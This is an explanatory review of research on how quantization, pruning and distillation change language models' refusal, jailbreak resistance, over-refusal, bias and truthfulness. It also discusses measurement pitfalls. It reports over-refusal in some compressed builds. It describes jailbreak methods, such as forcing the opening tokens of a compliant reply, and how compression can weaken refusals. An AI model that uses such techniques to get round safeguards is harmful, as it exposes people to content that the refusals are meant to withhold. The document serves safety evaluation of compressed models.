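# How quantization, pruning and distillation affect the safety and value behaviour of language models

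## What compression does to a language model and how safety behaviour is measured

Model compression makes a trained language model smaller, so that it needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. The three main methods are quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits each, pruning, which removes some of the numbers, and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The compressed model is meant to behave like the original, and developers usually check this by measuring how well it predicts ordinary text and answers exam-style questions. Those tests don't show whether it still declines dangerous requests and avoids popular myths and stereotypes.

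Developers compress language models to save memory. A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers set during training. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, which take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Even the Nvidia B200, a leading data-centre chip, holds only 192 gigabytes (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023, *AWQ*), and a phone or laptop holds far less.

Almost every widely used model has been quantized, according to *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026). Developers run their safety evaluation at full precision and rarely repeat it on the smaller copy that people talk to. Often a third party makes that copy, which can be done with a single command, as *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) notes. Below, the original model is the model at its full 16-bit precision, and a build is a compressed copy made with a particular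 method and setting. Outside researchers can compress only models whose weights they can download, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models of 1 to 70 billion parameters.

### Quantization

A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible bit patterns and a 4-bit number has sixteen. Quantizing to 4 bits thus means choosing sixteen allowed values and moving every weight to the nearest one. Quantizers usually do this separately for small groups of weights, often 32 to 128 at a time. For a group of weights $w$ and $N$ bits, Lin and colleagues write the rule as

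$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the step between neighbouring allowed values. Take a group whose weights run from −0.8 to 0.7. The largest absolute value is 0.8, so at 4 bits the step is 0.8/8 = 0.1, and the allowed values are −0.8, −0.7 and so on up to 0.7. A weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. The difference of 0.034 is its rounding error.

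A single large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the lowest weight in the example were −3.2, the step would grow to 0.4 and 0.234 would become 0.4. With smaller groups, a large weight affects fewer others, but each group's step size takes up space. The default 4-bit builds in Kaya's experiments, with groups of 64, come to 4.5 bits per weight. The gap can be larger: Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, measured a "4-bit" build of the model Qwen3.6-27B at 5.2 bits per weight and a "2-bit" build at 2.8, because both keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Two builds with the same label may therefore have lost quite different amounts of precision.

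Some weights matter far more than others. Lin and colleagues found that simply rounding the weights of OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, to 3 bits raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Keeping the 1% of weight channels that receive the largest inputs at 16 bits brought perplexity back down to 11.39, while keeping the 1% with the largest weights barely helped (22.37). They identified the channels with the largest inputs by running a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the model. Most of the better compression methods depend on such data.

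The formats that recur in safety studies are these:

- GPTQ, from Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, rounds a layer's weights column by column and after each step adjusts the weights still unrounded, so that the layer's output on the calibration data changes as little as possible.
- AWQ multiplies the weights that receive large inputs by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. With a factor of 2, the weight 0.234 becomes 0.468, rounds to 0.5 and acts as 0.25, which halves the error in the example.
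- GGUF k-quants belong to llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. They pack weights into super-blocks of 256 with several scales inside each, according to *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), and some variants mix precisions.
- The usual 8-bit method, from Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, rounds both weights and inputs to 8 bits but leaves the roughly 0.1% of input dimensions with extreme values at 16 bits. It about halves memory.

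Some systems also quantize the KV cache, which stores intermediate values computed for earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) so that the model can reuse those values while writing a reply.

### Pruning

Pruning sets weights to zero or deletes whole neurons or layers. Sparsity is the share of weights set to zero. The oldest rule, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest weights, but it works badly on large language models. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) reports that magnitude pruning preserved the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter OPT model only up to 10% sparsity, and that accuracy collapsed beyond 30%.

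The trouble is that a small weight can carry a large signal. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore score each weight by its size times the size of the input it receives:

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

Here $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the overall magnitude of input $j$ across the calibration data. Suppose a neuron has weights 0.2 and 0.5, and their inputs have magnitudes 10 and 1. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.2 because it is the smaller weight. The new method, Wanda, scores the weights 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so it removes the 0.5, which changes the output less. Wanda compares weights only with others feeding the same output, and it leaves the remaining weights unchanged. SparseGPT uses a score that takes more computation and also accounts for correlations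 between inputs, and it adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes. At 50% sparsity on LLaMA-2-7B, this extra computation did not improve the average score across seven ability tests. Both methods averaged 56.2%, compared with 59.7% for the original model and 51.1% for magnitude pruning.

The effect of pruning also depends on where the zeros may fall. Unstructured pruning allows them anywhere, which does the least damage but gives little speed-up on ordinary hardware. The 2:4 pattern keeps two of every four consecutive weights, a regularity that Nvidia chips can exploit. However, it sometimes forces the method to delete a weight that unstructured pruning would keep, and Wanda's average in the same comparison drops to 48.8%. Layer pruning removes entire layers, on the reasoning that many middle layers change the signal only slightly. But in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM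 Compression* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), removing a quarter of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B reduced its accuracy on a test of factual recall from 26.0% to 2.3%.

### Distillation

Distillation involves two models, a large teacher and a small student. At each point in a text both produce a score $z_i$ for every possible next token, and the scores convert into probabilities. In the standard form, which Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, set out, training pushes the student's probabilities $q_i$ towards the teacher's probabilities $p_i$ by minimising

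$$L=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i},\qquad p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)}$$

with $q_i$ computed in the same way from the student's scores. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Imagine that after a harmful request the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.90, "Sure" 0.05 and everything else 0.05, while the student gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The loss is about 0.24, and most of the pressure goes into raising "Sorry". The temperature $T$ flattens the probabilities so that unlikely tokens count for more: at $T=2$ the teacher's figures become roughly 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16.

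A simpler form of distillation discards the teacher's probabilities. The teacher answers a set of prompts, and the student trains on the answers as it would on any other text, by raising the probability of each token in them. This needs no access to the teacher's internals, so it also works when the teacher is a closed commercial model. The student learns which token the teacher picked but not how probable the alternatives were.

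Distillation often follows pruning. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) evaluates Nvidia's Minitron models, which Nvidia made by cutting Llama-3.1-8B to about half its size and then training the smaller model with the original as teacher. In every form of distillation, the student is trained only on the prompts in the training set. Lin and colleagues used Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. A student trained on a set with few harmful requests gets little direct training in refusing them.

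### The tests

The studies draw on a fairly stable stock of benchmarks.

| Behaviour | Test | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | AdvBench | 520 short harmful instructions | share declined (the refusal rate) |
| Jailbreak resistance | WildJailbreak, StrongREJECT | harmful requests in a disguise such as role play | share fulfilled |
| Over-refusal | XSTest | 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous | share declined |
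| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | questions that invite a popular misconception | share of true answers |
| Social bias | BBQ | questions about people from different groups, often with too little information to answer | share of correct answers, "unknown" where the text is ambiguous |
| Social bias | StereoSet | a stereotyped continuation against an alternative | share stereotyped, ideally 50% |
| Moral judgement | ETHICS | everyday situations to judge as acceptable or wrong | agreement with human labels |
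| Moral judgement | MoralChoice | two possible actions in a moral scenario | share choosing the clearly better action |
| Knowledge | MMLU | exam questions with four options | accuracy |
| Reasoning | GSM8K | school mathematics in several steps | accuracy of the final number |

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The over-refusal test measures how often a model refuses harmless requests. It is needed because a model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate on harmful ones.

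Perplexity stands beside these as the usual measure of general quality. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_{<t})\right)$$

so a model that gave every correct next token a probability of one in ten would score 10.

To put different tests on one scale, researchers divide the compressed model's score by the original model's score. This ratio is called retention, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a retention of 75%. Retention can mislead when it is used to compare losses in safety with losses in ability. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so a model that falls from 60% to pure guessing still has a retention of 42%. On GSM8K, where guessing scores almost nothing, its retention would be near zero. If the refusal rate on harmful requests falls from 98% to 96%, retention is still 98%, but the number of harmful requests the model fulfils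 may have doubled. Judging whether safety fails before or after ability therefore requires the raw rates as well as the ratios.

The simplest way to count refusals is to search each reply for phrases such as "I cannot", but this can miss many of them. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) checked such a detector against human labels on 90 replies and found that it caught a third of the refusals. One family of models used a curly apostrophe that the phrase list did not contain, and other replies put the refusal after a long preamble. (The sample deliberately included such cases; without them the detector caught 60%.) After repairs it caught 80%, and WildGuard, a classifier that uses both the request and the reply, caught 95%. The human labels were also imperfect, since the two annotators agreed only moderately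 before settling their differences.

If a detector misses the same share of refusals in the original and compressed models, it can only understate a real difference between them. But if compression changes how a model phrases its refusals, the detector may miss a different share and report a difference that doesn't exist. Across eight models below 2 billion parameters, the repaired detector recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals at 4 bits. Abbas and colleagues estimated from the human labels that the true drop was 3.6 points, and that harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points, since a reply can fail to refuse without helping the person asking.

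The limit on reply length also affects safety measurements. In one test, Kaya starts each reply with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and lets the model under test continue. These tokens come from a copy of the same model altered to stop it refusing. An automatic judge found harmful content in 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, while human labellers found it in 38.3%. A 128-token limit had cut off many replies just as they began to comply, and the humans tended to count those as harmful.

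Multiple-choice results can depend heavily on how the answers are scored. A researcher can score each answer by the probability the model gives to its text, or list the answers as A, B and C and check which letter the model favours. Abbas and colleagues tried both methods on the same models. Llama-3.2-1B chose "unknown" on 0.6% of BBQ's ambiguous questions with the first method and on 47.8% with the second. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from invented ones, the 4-bit build of another small model gained 9.8 points with one method and lost 13.6 with the other. Small models often favour a position in the list rather than an answer, and quantization changes that preference. A good multiple-choice score also doesn't guarantee good behaviour in free text. Ferrara reports builds of Qwen3.6-27B that answer about 97% of ambiguous BBQ items correctly but include an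 unprompted stereotype in roughly a quarter of their open-ended answers.

### Flips and net shifts

A rate can stay the same even when many individual answers change. The table below uses invented data to compare an original model with a compressed build on the same 100 harmful requests.

| | Build refuses | Build complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Original complies | 10 | 10 | 20 |
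| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Both models refuse 80 requests, but 20 labels have changed, 10 in each direction. Each changed label is called a flip. The net shift is the change in the refusal rate after opposite flips cancel, which here is zero.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared six quantization schemes on seven ability tests. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Wrong answers became right about as often as right answers became wrong, even though there are more ways to be wrong. The researchers explain this by the margin, which is the gap in probability between a model's chosen answer and the next best one. Wrong answers have smaller margins, so a small disturbance changes them more often. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MMLU, one 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2%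 of the wrong ones.

Dutta and colleagues conclude that flips are a better test of a build than accuracy, because a build is supposed to substitute for the original. Flips are a fair test of whether the two behave alike, but a build with many flips is not necessarily less safe. Kaya found that 8-bit builds of three small chat models, which predict text almost exactly as well as the originals, changed the label on 3 to 10% of harmful requests, while the overall rate changed by no more than the margin of error. Many replies are close to the line between complying and refusing, and a tiny disturbance to an early token can tip them either way. The 4-bit builds of Abbas and colleagues show the same pattern on TruthfulQA, with flips on 3 to 8% of questions and net shifts of 1.3 points or less.

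So evidence for a loss of safety has to come from clearly more labels flipping towards compliance than towards refusal. The 10–10 split in the table is not evidence of a loss. If 17 labels had flipped towards compliance and 3 towards refusal, it would be, because a fair coin would produce a split that uneven only about 3 times in 1,000. McNemar's test, the usual statistical test for such paired data, works this way and ignores the labels that did not change. For bias, the net shift has to be measured separately for each demographic group. Wu and colleagues found that preferences for stereotypes can rise for some groups and fall for others while the total hardly changes, and these opposite shifts need not be noise.

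### Two expectations about what fails first

There are two plausible stories about how safety behaviour should fare as compression gets heavier, and they predict opposite orders of failure.

One view is that compression is likely to damage safety behaviour before other abilities, because safety behaviour is a thin, late addition. Developers train a model to refuse after it has learned language, facts and reasoning. Earlier work that Kaya summarises suggests that refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply and depends on a single "refusal direction" in the model's internal activations, along which refused and accepted requests differ. In many open models, supplying the opening words of a compliant answer is enough to bypass refusal. Compression methods also use calibration data, usually ordinary text, to determine what to protect. Ferrara argues that this data contains no information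 about preventing bias, and the same concern applies to refusal. On this view, a compressed model could keep its perplexity and MMLU score while its refusal rate fell.

The rival view is that refusal survives compression because it is among the most common and most strongly trained behaviours of a chat model. Dutta and colleagues found that answers with a large margin rarely change, and that easy tests produce fewer flips than hard ones. With the same 4-bit method, 3 to 6% of answers flipped on a test of everyday physical common sense, against 8 to 16% on MMLU. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) includes both the margin and the frequency of an answer among its predictors of which facts a model loses. A chat model should favour refusing a plain request for bomb-making instructions by a very large margin, so multi-step arithmetic, where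 one wrong token spoils the result, should fail well before that refusal does.

Both arguments have gaps. The evidence that refusal is shallow comes largely from interventions that target its weak point, whereas rounding error is untargeted. The evidence on margins comes from multiple-choice questions, but a refusal is a whole reply that can depend on one early token. Each view may also be right about different prompts. After slight damage, a model may still refuse plain harmful requests but comply with jailbreaks, which already bring it close to complying. An average refusal rate over both kinds of prompt could not distinguish between the two accounts.

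## Refusal after weights are rounded to fewer bits

Researchers disagree about whether rounding a chat model's weights makes it refuse less. Some find that the quantized model loses most of its refusals, others find no change, and a few find that it refuses more.

The broadest audit that Kaya reviews covered 66 quantized variants. Its researchers scored them with an automatic judge, which they checked against human labels. No method was consistently the safest. At 4 bits, AWQ did well on Mistral-7B but made Llama-3.1-8B less safe, while another method, QUIK, did the reverse. At 2 bits the losses grew, mainly in Llama. AWQ's good result on Mistral-7B was not repeated in another audit. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compares 51 builds and reports that an AWQ build of Mistral-7B refused 16 points less often than its baseline. Some AWQ and GPTQ builds of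 smaller models lost more than 50 points, but no build in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit GGUF format, changed by more than 3.

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found ordinary quantization mostly harmless. They tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. They also varied the sampling temperature in six steps from 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token, to 1.0, where it samples tokens according to their probabilities. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 replies. In seven of the nine models, attacks succeeded no more often against the 4-bit build than against the original. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which already had the weakest defences at full precision and where the success rate of attacks rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

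Prasad and Pal found that the combined effect of low precision and high temperature was usually no larger than the sum of their separate effects. They conclude that 4-bit builds can be a reasonable choice for strongly aligned models. This is hard to reconcile with Kadadekar's AWQ results unless the outcome depends heavily on the model.

Model size may affect how much quantization weakens refusal. In *MOMAT* (2026), a paper on defending quantized models, quantization raised the success rate of attacks on a 7-billion-parameter model by 4.4 points on AdvBench and 3.0 points on a second set of harmful instructions. In a 13-billion-parameter model, the rates fell by 0.7 and 2.0 points. *MOMAT* attributes the difference to larger models having spare capacity to absorb the rounding error, but two models are too few to show that size is the cause.

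Kaya reports that Park, Kim and Lee (2026) also found that failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. They wrote the opening of a compliant answer into the model's own turn of the conversation and tested how GGUF builds continued it. Their paper is about the chat format, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, and quantization can damage a model's use of that format directly. Kaya found this in a build of Qwen2.5-3B that used MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. In 10.5% of its replies to 200 harmless prompts, the build failed to stop at the end of its answer and went on to write an invented user message. The rate was still 8.5% when Kaya ran the same rounded values as ordinary 16-bit weights, so the fault lies in the weights, not in the software for running 4-bit models. An MXFP4 build of the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B did not have this fault.

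Two methods can also change the same model's compliance with harmful requests in opposite directions. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 300 requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should decline. The original fulfilled 14.7% of them, an AWQ build 11.0% and a build made by plain 4-bit rounding 19.0%. Plain rounding raised compliance more on DeceptionBench, a set of requests to deceive people, often in morally grey situations, where it went from 42.7% to 53.7%. Audits also differ in the languages they cover. Kadadekar's exclude non-English prompts, while *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) also covers Korean and Arabic.

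A rise in measured compliance sometimes means only that the model has broken down. When Agnihotri and colleagues rounded Qwen3-1.7B to 4 bits, its compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 56.7% to 77.6%. But 42% of the rounded model's replies were largely repetition, compared with 3% for the original, and its score on a programming test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. When asked for the meanest possible insult, it kept repeating sentences about "insinuating", which was neither a refusal nor harmful. Rounding to 4 bits with AWQ instead left 92% of replies coherent and raised compliance by only 3.6 points.

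### How stable is a single refusal?

Some of the disagreement is noise, because a model's decision to refuse a given request is often unstable even without compression. Larsen, in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds. On 18 to 28% of prompts, the model refused in some of the 20 runs and complied in others. In an example from *Q-resafe* (2025), lowering the temperature of Llama-2-7B-chat from 0.9 to 0.7 turned a refusal into a harmful answer. In Prasad and Pal's experiment, the rate of unstable decisions reached 53% at temperature 1.0 for the most vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate had changed little.

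Kaya removed the randomness by always taking the most probable token. Generating 100 replies a second time from the same weights gave identical text, but the 8-bit builds reproduced only 7 to 35% of the original replies word for word. Their labels flipped on 3 to 10% of harmful requests, with no clear net shift. For the 4-bit builds, 8 to 18.5% of labels flipped.

For a user who samples replies in the normal way, switching from the original Llama-3.2-3B to its 4-bit build changed individual outcomes hardly more than asking the original again. When Kaya turned random sampling back on, two runs of the original disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, while a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit build disagreed on 19.4%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the corresponding figures were 15.1% and 18.1%, and repeated runs showed that its 4-bit build was somewhat less consistent with itself than the original.

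Flips limit how small an effect an audit can detect. If a share $d$ of $n$ labels flips, and flips in both directions are equally likely, the net shift has a standard error of about

$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

With 300 prompts and 15% of labels flipping, the standard error of the net shift is 2.2 points, so chance alone will often produce a shift of up to 4 points in either direction. The SORRY-Bench results for Qwen3-4B, a rise of 4.3 points with plain rounding and a fall of 3.7 with AWQ, are about that size. The 11-point rise on DeceptionBench is well outside that range. Many of the small gains and losses in the audits may be due to chance, but the losses of 16 points or more in Kadadekar's matrix are clearly too large for that.

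### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya's study tests whether there is a real shift beyond this noise, and whether quantization specifically causes it or any disturbance of the same size would. It covers the chat versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main 4-bit builds use plain rounding in groups of 64 weights. Kaya fixed the main tests before collecting the data for them, but recorded them in a private repository rather than a public registry. Every test compares flips in one direction with flips in the other.

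The table gives the net shift in harmful compliance between the original model and its 4-bit build, in percentage points, for two main settings. In the forced start, the model receives one of 562 plain harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. In the free start, it receives one of 400 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and begins the reply itself. The last column gives the shift for the plain requests without the forced tokens.

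| Model | Forced start | Free start with jailbreaks | Plain requests, nothing forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | −2.3 | +2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | −10.3 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 | +0.2 |

Only three of these shifts remain statistically significant after correction for the number of tests: Qwen2.5-3B's +6.2 and +2.7, and Llama-3.2-3B's −10.3. None of the 8-bit builds shows a significant shift.

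When the opening of its reply was forced, Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content for 18.0% of requests at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits. The judge found only the 4-bit reply harmful for 68 requests and only the full-precision reply harmful for 33. Forcing just two tokens produced a shift of similar size. With nothing forced, the model complied with 9 harmful requests (1.6%) at full precision and 24 (4.3%) at 4 bits, so its refusal rate stayed above 95%.

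Human labels gave a much larger estimate for the forced start, 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs in which the judge had found only one reply harmful, and found harm only in the 4-bit reply in 34 pairs and only in the original's reply in 9. These pairs account for about 4.4 of the 19.4 points. The other 15 come from a random sample of 50 pairs on which the judge had given both replies the same verdict. Half of that sample represents 393 pairs that the judge considered harmless, so each of those 25 pairs counts for almost 16 prompts, and five of them can move the estimate by 14 points. The human labels are strong evidence for the direction of the shift but much weaker evidence for its size. The judge's estimate of 6.2 points is probably too low, but it rests on far more data. Llama Guard, a safety classifier that Kaya used as a second judge, gave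 an estimate of 11.0 points.

Llama-3.2-3B changed in the opposite direction, fulfilling 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. Fifty-four prompts worked only on the original and 13 only on the 4-bit build. The drop was the same size when Kaya allowed replies three times as long, and there was also a drop, of 7.2 points, by Llama Guard's classifications. But when Kaya began the replies to the same prompts with "Sure, here is", the difference between the two versions almost disappeared. The 4-bit build differs mainly in being more likely to begin with a refusal.

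Of the three original models, Llama-3.2-3B complied most often with plain harmful requests, at 6.4%, but only it became more cautious after quantization. These results don't fit the idea that quantization simply exposes defences that were already weak.

An audit can overstate an effect, as happened with Qwen3-4B. On a first set of 200 jailbreak prompts, the model's 4-bit build complied 10 points more often than the original (p < 0.001). On 400 new prompts, the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction. A small real effect may still exist. On SORRY-Bench, Kaya measured a rise of 3.8 points for this model, close to the 4.3 points that Agnihotri and colleagues found with plain 4-bit rounding of Qwen3-4B.

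### More refusal without better judgement

At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B refused more prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, whether or not the request was harmful, so its lower compliance with jailbreaks doesn't necessarily mean it is safer. Kaya gave the models 210 harmless requests with the same kind of role play and elaborate framing as jailbreaks. Llama-3.2-3B refused 9.5% of them at full precision and 15.2% at 4 bits. Its refusal rate on XSTest's plain requests stayed the same.

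Signal detection theory offers a way to separate wariness from judgement. It treats refusal as a threshold on a noisy internal impression of how harmful a request is, and it measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart by

$$d'=z(\text{share of harmful requests refused})-z(\text{share of harmless requests refused})$$

where $z$ converts a share into the corresponding point on a normal curve. A model that refuses more of everything has moved its threshold, and $d'$ stays the same. A model that has become better at recognising harm has a higher $d'$. If every jailbreak prompt that a model did not fulfil counts as refused, Kaya's figures give

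$$d'_{\text{original}}=z(0.550)-z(0.095)=1.44,\qquad d'_{\text{build}}=z(0.652)-z(0.152)=1.42$$

These values are approximate because the judge used slightly different rules for harmful and harmless requests, but they show no sign of better judgement. The comparison on harmless requests was exploratory and rests on 17 requests that only the build refused and 5 that only the original refused.

The Qwen models refused fewer harmless requests after quantization. Qwen2.5-3B's refusals on XSTest fell from 26.0% to 19.6%, although the change was not significant after correction. The drop matches the model's greater tendency to continue harmful replies. Qwen3-4B's refusals of harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks fell from 21.0% to 12.4%. These two quantized models may be slightly more useful than the originals for ordinary questions.

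### Rounding error against random error

Qwen2.5-3B became more compliant and Llama-3.2-3B less, which could have two explanations. The direction of the change could depend on the model, and perhaps almost any damage makes Llama-3.2-3B more cautious and Qwen2.5-3B less so. Or it could depend on the particular rounding error, in which case a different error of the same size might push the same model the other way.

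Kaya tested this by building models with false rounding errors. If $W$ is the original weights and $E$ is the rounding error, the 4-bit build has weights $W+E$. In the earlier example of 0.234 rounding to 0.2, $E$ is −0.034.

1. Kaya first added the real error to the original weights and stored the result at 16 bits, so that 0.234 became 0.2 without any 4-bit format. This build reproduced both shifts (+4.8 and −10.7 points), which shows that they come from the changed weights and not from the software that handles 4-bit numbers.
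2. The mirrored build has weights $W-E$. The weight moves just as far in the opposite direction, to 0.268.
3. In three shuffled builds, each weight receives the error of a randomly chosen weight in its own group of 64. The errors are the same as before, but they fall on different weights.
4. In three Gaussian builds, random noise replaces the errors. Kaya scaled the noise so that each row of weights changed by the same total amount as under real rounding.
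5. Two further builds add half and twice the real error, which turns 0.234 into 0.217 and 0.166.

Each model was tested in the setting where it had shifted. The results are net shifts in percentage points.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three builds) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
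| Gaussian (three builds) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random builds average +0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 in Llama-3.2-3B, both close to zero. Reversing the error reverses the sign of the estimated shift. Neither reversed-error result is clearly different from zero, but both are clearly different from the result for the real build. Halving or doubling the error changes the shift nearly in proportion.

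A simple linear picture accounts for most of this. Suppose that a small change in weight $i$ changes the compliance rate by $g_i$ per unit. The total shift is then roughly

$$\text{shift}\approx\sum_i g_i E_i$$

Flipping the sign of every $E_i$ flips the sign of the sum, and halving every $E_i$ halves the sum. Shuffling the errors pairs them with different values of $g_i$, so the sum is about as likely to be positive as negative. On this picture, whether a 4-bit build moves towards or away from refusal depends on how its many small errors happen to be distributed across the weights that matter for refusal.

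The mirrored build also shows how much of each shift a linear account misses. Half the difference between the real and mirrored shifts is the part that changes sign with the error, which is +4.6 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −7.0 in Llama-3.2-3B. Half their sum is the part that stays the same when the error is reversed, which is −3.3 points in Llama-3.2-3B. Up to a third of Llama's shift could therefore be a general tendency to become more cautious when its weights are disturbed. The shuffled builds also suggest such a tendency, since their average shift is −4.8 points, almost half the real shift.

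Kaya classifies both shifts as specific to the rounding error because the real builds differ clearly from the average of the random ones. This is good evidence against a general lean as the main cause, but weaker evidence that rounding errors, as a class, do anything that random errors don't. Although the random builds' effects average near zero, some individual effects are large. One Gaussian build made Llama-3.2-3B comply 6.5 points more often, and one shuffled build made it comply 7.3 points less often. The random builds have a standard deviation of about 5 points in Llama-3.2-3B and 2 in Qwen2.5-3B, so the real Llama build is 1.8 standard deviations from the random average and the real Qwen build is 2.8. With only six random builds per model, Llama's result could well be within the normal variation among random builds. Kaya's confidence intervals don't settle this, because they account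 for the choice of prompts but not for the small number of random builds.

On either reading, each build has its own particular rounding error, and somebody choosing a build cannot tell from the size of that error how it will affect refusal. Razan and Shivam (2026), whom Kaya cites, compared real 4-bit errors with random noise, looking only at the first token of each reply. They found that the refusals that broke were the ones that were weakest at full precision, and that the noise model predicted too few flips. Their result helps to identify which prompts are at risk, but not whether the overall refusal rate will rise or fall.

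### Why perplexity and bit width are poor guides

Kaya's other builds show that neither perplexity nor bit width reliably predicts refusal. The table's perplexity columns give each build's increase over the original model, measured on the original's own replies to 200 harmless prompts. Kaya ran the Q4_K_M builds in a different program, so their perplexity cannot be compared with that of the other builds.

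| 4-bit build | Bits per weight | Perplexity, Qwen2.5-3B | Forced-start shift, Qwen2.5-3B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B | Free-start shift, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 4.50 | +15% | +6.2 | +4% | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +8% | +4.8 | +3% | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | failed | failed | +4% | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | +30% | −0.7 | +7% | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | not comparable | −1.2 | not comparable | +2.5 |

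In Qwen2.5-3B, the MXFP4 build lost more general quality than any other build but showed no shift in refusal. In Llama-3.2-3B, plain rounding and AWQ have the same bit width and nearly the same perplexity, but only plain rounding changed how often the model complied with jailbreaks. Using more bits did not reliably preserve refusal. Plain rounding of Qwen2.5-3B in smaller groups of 32 takes 5.00 bits per weight, the same as Q4_K_M, and still raised harmful compliance by 4.1 points. A mixed recipe that keeps some layers at 6 bits raised it by 8.0 points.

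The clearest example is the Llama-3.2-3B build with half the real error. It complied with jailbreaks 5.8 points less often than the original, but its perplexity was only 0.5% higher, which a routine check would probably miss. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou found in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* that refusal can also change without a clear change in general quality when developers round the KV cache instead of the weights. Only the GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B would certainly have failed a perplexity check. Its perplexity rose more than ten-thousandfold, and Kaya excluded it as a failed conversion.

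Llama's MXFP4 build complicates this account a little, because it moved the model further towards refusal than plain rounding did, even though the two rounding errors are almost unrelated (the cosine between them is 0.07, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation). GPTQ also moved Llama towards refusal, but two of the five kinds of 4-bit build, AWQ and Q4_K_M, showed no such shift. Any general tendency towards refusal is therefore too weak to predict what a new build will do, though it may still be larger than the third that the mirrored build suggests.

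Q4_K_M did well in both Kaya's study and Kadadekar's matrix, so it is the safest choice among the 4-bit formats they tested. Kaya's Q4_K_M builds still flipped 15.8% of labels in Qwen2.5-3B and 11.5% in Llama-3.2-3B, but flips in opposite directions cancelled out. Kaya's measurements don't explain why, so Q4_K_M may not do as well in other models. An 8-bit format is more cautious where memory allows.

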